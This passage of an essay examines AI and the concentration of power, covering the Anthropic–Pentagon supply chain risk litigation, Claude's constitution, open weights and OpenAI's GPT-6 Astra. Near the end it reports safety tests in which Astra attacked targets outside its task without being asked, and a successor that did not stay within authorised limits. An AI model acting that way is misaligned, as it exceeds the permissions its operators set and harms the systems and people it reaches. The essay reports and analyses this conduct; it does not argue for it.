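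That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, and AI could assemble them into a detailed account of millions of lives. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

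Pentagon officials said they did not want to do what Anthropic feared. The radio station WFMD quoted their spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The officials objected to needing a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for them, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

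On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

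The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the company would not dictate how the military fights. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He also barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

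The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. The government had justified its measures with a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what users typed into it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that the government had stretched a law about sabotage by an "adversary". But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose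 any supplier it likes.

Challenges under the second statute go to a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing how the military buys AI during a conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the decision and wrote, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

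On 25 September the same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it had refused some requests from government users. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under the statute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited.

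The majority also found that the designation did not punish Anthropic for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the department kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract clause. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same events, giving more weight to what officials said at the time. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling because she read the statute differently. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

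Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep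 Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may still use it.

### Whether a firm may refuse an elected government

The government's best argument is democratic, since voters chose the president and Congress passes the laws that bind him, while nobody elected Amodei. The appeals court ended its opinion on this point. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) prints the passage, in which the judges leave it to the president and the secretary to balance the danger of an AI model shutting down during an operation against the danger of one picking the wrong targets.

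Anthropic's best argument resembles Constant's duty not to help carry out an unjust law. A company that declines to sell something has only the power to refuse. It cannot order a strike or call one off. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and as long as he does, Anthropic's refusal determines what Claude does but leaves the Pentagon free to use another model for the same purpose. If only one company could build such a system, its refusal would determine national policy, and the government's complaint would be much stronger.

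How a company refuses also matters. A contract rule that both sides can read before a war starts leaves a general less dependent on the company than having to call an executive for permission in the middle of an operation. If Michael described Anthropic's offer correctly, it would have made soldiers dependent on the company's goodwill, which is what Pettit means by domination.

The same reasoning limits how the government may respond. It respects the company's right to refuse if it simply buys elsewhere. But if it forbids thousands of other firms to do any business with the company, as Hegseth's first order did, it uses its power as a customer to make refusal ruinous, and other suppliers will notice. The exclusion the appeals court upheld is narrower and closer to an ordinary choice of supplier, although it also stops contractors from choosing Claude for their defence work.

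The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the limits partly to officials in the executive branch, not just to elected legislators. These officials decide for themselves what the law permits, often in secret, and a court may not hear about it for years. Congress could settle much of the dispute by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that neither a secretary nor a chief executive would set them alone.

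The two rulings also dealt with different kinds of limit. Anthropic's contract restricted the scope of the Pentagon's use, and Lin stressed that the company had no technical means to enforce that restriction. Katsas stressed the model's training. Training affects capability, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it even when a general is entitled to ask for it.

### Claude's constitution

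Part of that training uses a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, published in its present form in January 2026. One clause tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and the clause asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Its tests of legitimacy are whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and acts openly.

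This is an attempt to give an AI that may replace human jailers the same willingness to disobey as Constant's jailer. The resemblance goes further, since the document also asks Claude to stop helping if Anthropic's own leaders commit extreme misconduct, but not to deceive or sabotage them.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic itself holds power. It wrote the clause, trains the model to follow it and can revise it. Napoleon was in a similar position in 1815, when he supervised Constant's draft constitution. Anthropic's document also covers the company's general models but not some specialised ones. An executive who wanted an obedient system could therefore try to train one without the clause, and anyone he imprisoned would have no court to appeal to.

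A defender can reply that a published clause is better than a secret one. Outsiders can read it, test whether Claude refuses, and notice if Anthropic deletes it. Many employees would have to help retrain the model, and some might refuse or tell the press. This protection weakens as AI takes over the employees' work. Tests may also miss a hidden loyalty. The clause would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic could examine the training, which is a task for the embedded evaluators.

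Other governments and companies may not want such a clause. If courts accept the broad reading of "manipulate", a model trained to refuse to help with a coup could count as a supply chain risk for the same reason as one trained to refuse a lawful order. Military buyers would have to decide whether they want a model to refuse to help with a coup enough to risk it refusing lawful orders too.

### Spreading capability

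People who want to spread AI argue, like Hayek, that power is less dangerous when many people hold it. Zuckerberg made this case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He defended publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run or change the model. According to the Hindustan Times, Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to such models. Open weights also address the complaint against Claude's constitution, because users who distrust a company's rules can replace them.

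Governments can spread AI capability without publishing it. Competition law can keep several developers in business so that none can dictate terms. Forethought's researchers recommend that a government share its access to advanced AI among several branches. A court with its own system could examine the executive's legal arguments without relying on the executive's system to explain them. For this to work, the systems should come from different developers so that they do not all make the same mistakes.

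The main objection to spreading capability is that, as with the factories on a river, one holder can cause some harms alone. One laboratory could design and release a dangerous virus, however careful the others are. The table below compares the risk of such a disaster with the risk of domination, using illustrative assumptions. A sole holder has a 10% chance of using its lead to dominate everyone else, and this chance is divided by the number of equally capable holders. Each holder also has a small, independent chance of causing a disaster alone.

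| Number of holders | Chance that one dominates the rest | Chance of a disaster if each holder's risk is 0.1% | Chance of a disaster if each holder's risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

If each holder's risk is 0.1%, ten holders are safer than one or a hundred. If the risk is 1%, the best number is about three. A country should therefore spread some capabilities more widely than others. It could give every court and legislature a system that drafts legal arguments, but let only a few laboratories, or none, use one that designs viruses. Open weights make this hard, because anyone who downloads a model gets all its abilities and can often remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

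Buterin proposes to reduce the harm any one holder can do. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls this d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone command over them, such as secure software, faster vaccines and better ventilation against airborne disease. In the table, this would lower the risk from each holder, so more people could safely have the technology.

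Buterin's reply works well where one fix protects everybody. If a defender is first to find a flaw in a widely used program, a single update can close it for millions of people. His reply works less well against a new virus, because a vaccine takes time to make and deliver even after someone has designed it. His proposed emergency switch for AI chips suggests that he does not rely on defence alone.

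### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a choice among these remedies in September 2026, when it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety policy. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

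OpenAI and its chosen testers still have the capability, though this restriction looks like a cap to an ordinary customer, who will not get help breaking into a bank's computers. In terms of the town official example, OpenAI has selected better holders, who can still do everything the model makes possible. To reduce the extent of the power, it would have had to leave the model untrained, remove the ability from it, or destroy its weights.

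There is still a good case for the restriction, because the selected users can look for flaws and repair them before criminals have an equally capable model. Anthropic made a similar choice in April, when it offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Publishing Astra's weights would have given the same abilities to anyone, including people who could then attack a hospital without accomplices.

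The drawback is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Even if it chooses well, customers and officials come to depend on its goodwill for tools their rivals lack. If a government made the choice instead, it would have the same advantage over its critics. Publishing the criteria and letting excluded applicants appeal to an independent body would make the choice fairer without weakening the capability.

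Choosing careful users also does little about what the system may do on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI still had the model after withholding it from customers.
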